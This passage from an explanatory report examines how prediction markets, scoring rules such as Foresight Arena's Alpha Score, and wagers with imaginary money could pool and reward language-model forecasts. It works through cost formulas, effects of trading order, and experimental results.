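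In practice, traders buy shares that pay 1 if they are right. Begin and colleagues give the formula for the cost, which is the change in

b × log(e^(yes shares/b) + e^(no shares/b))

Moving the price from 0.60 to 0.70 takes 44.2 "yes" shares and costs 28.8. If the event happens, the shares pay 44.2, for a profit of 15.4. The operator takes the other side of every trade. Each trader starts at the price the previous trader left, so the intermediate prices cancel when the operator's gains and losses are added up. In a yes-or-no market that starts at 0.50, the operator therefore loses at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, however many traders take part.

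This rule prevents the cascade described earlier, because a third trader with a "no" signal profits by moving the price down from 0.84 to 0.70. But a signal is still worth less as others trade. With b at 100, a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth 8.2 to the first trader, 6.9 to the second, and 4.4 to the third if the first two agreed. If a signal costs 5, the third trader will not buy one in that case.

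### Order, secrecy and duplicated evidence

When several traders hold the same evidence, the order of trading determines who gets paid for it. Suppose two models read the same document, which implies a probability of 0.80. The first moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 and earns the whole reward. The second finds the price already correct and earns nothing. The price reflects the document only once, as it should, but the market rewards speed, so a model that expects to trade second has no reason to read the document.

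This assumes the second model treats the price as already reflecting the document. If it instead treats the price as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of 4 by 4 again and moves the price to 0.94. The combined forecast is overconfident, and the second model loses 11.5 on average. A model trained on its profits could learn to avoid this mistake, but one that only reads about the market in its prompt might repeat it.

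Traders who can trade more than once may hide what they know. Chen, Devanur and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which traders misled others about their information and profited later. Whether this is profitable depends on how the traders' pieces of evidence are related. In the cascade example, a trader able to act both before and after another would earn 8.2 on average by trading honestly at once and 6.9 by waiting. It would earn only 3.1 by first moving the price the wrong way and then correcting it, even if the other trader believed the false price.

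The result reverses when facts are informative only in combination. In the earlier connector example, one agent knows which type a customer ordered and the other knows which type arrived. Suppose each is independently the common type 60 per cent of the time, so the chance that they match is 52 per cent. The first agent to trade can move the price only to 60 or 40 per cent, and earns about 2 on average. Its trade reveals its fact, so the second agent knows the answer and earns about 67. Both agents would therefore rather wait, and the price may stay at 52 per cent until it is too late to be useful. Sealed forecasts wouldn't solve this, so the operator would have to collect the agents' facts instead.

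Existing experiments with language models provide little evidence about these strategies. In the markets that Begin and colleagues ran, where ten agents did no better than one, a fixed rule converted each agent's confidence into a trade, so the agents could not decide to wait, bluff or trade less. An agent bought only if its confidence exceeded the price, and it spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference. At a price of 0.60, for example, an agent with 95 per cent confidence spent 35 per cent of its wealth.

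### Sealed forecasts against a market price

An operator can use prices from an existing market without asking models to trade. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public test that does this with yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each agent first submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts, which fixes them without revealing them, so other agents can't see them in time to copy them. After the deadline, each agent publishes its forecasts, and a program checks them against the fingerprint.

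Each agent's Alpha Score is the Brier penalty of the market price at the deadline minus the agent's own Brier penalty. If the price is 0.60 and an agent reports 0.80, it scores +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.80, the agent therefore gains 0.04 on average, which is the squared difference between its report and the price. An agent that repeats the price always scores zero.

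The agents' forecasts are secret, but the market price is public. The test's standard agent can look up recent prices and makes its forecasts within ten minutes of the deadline. All the agents may therefore start from the same price, and a plain average of their forecasts would give that price too much weight. Suppose the price is 0.60 and three agents, each with independent evidence, all report 0.70. Their average is 0.70, but the earlier formula for combining independent evidence gives 0.85 when the price is used as the shared starting point.

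Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting a small advantage over the market takes about 350 resolved forecasts if the average Alpha Score is 0.02, and about 1,400 if it is 0.01. This assumes that forecasts typically differ from the price by 0.15. The system is running, but its published leaderboard comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence of how skilled the real models named on it are or how they respond to the score. Anyone can also register several agents and advertise the one with the best record, which may just have been lucky.

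A score is used instead of trading profits because profits depend on much more than the forecast. The paper cites Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16 and 31 per cent on the exchange Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1 per cent. Differences in timing, bet size and choice of questions could have contributed, so an operator who rewarded models by profit would be rewarding trading skill as well as accuracy.

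### Bets with imaginary money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* tested whether a stake described only in the prompt has any effect. Three models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In half the runs, they also started with a million units of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds.

The models were right 81.5 per cent of the time when they bet and 79.1 per cent when they didn't. With only nine runs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Accuracy improved faster with betting, rising 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 without it (p = 0.011). Part of that difference comes from a worse start, since the betting models were 4.1 points behind in the first round and 4.9 points ahead in the last.

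Bet size was more informative. Bets of up to 1,000 units were right 74 per cent of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more were right. An operator could use such bets as weights, much as WALLA does, with no real money involved.

But the models did not bet as if they wanted the highest expected winnings. At even odds, a bettor with that goal would put the maximum on its surest predictions in every round. The starting money alone covers nine maximum bets per round, or more than 300 over all the runs, yet the models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. Caution may explain this, since a bettor who wants to avoid ruin spreads its money. The models may also have used bets to state their confidence, which the models without bets had no opportunity to do. A better test would ask both groups for a confidence level and promise winnings to only one.

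The clearest response to payouts is therefore in WALLA, where training on past results taught the networks when to bet but not when to stop. The models' forecasts still didn't change. No experiment has yet shown a language model forecasting more independently because a wager or market rewarded it for doing so.
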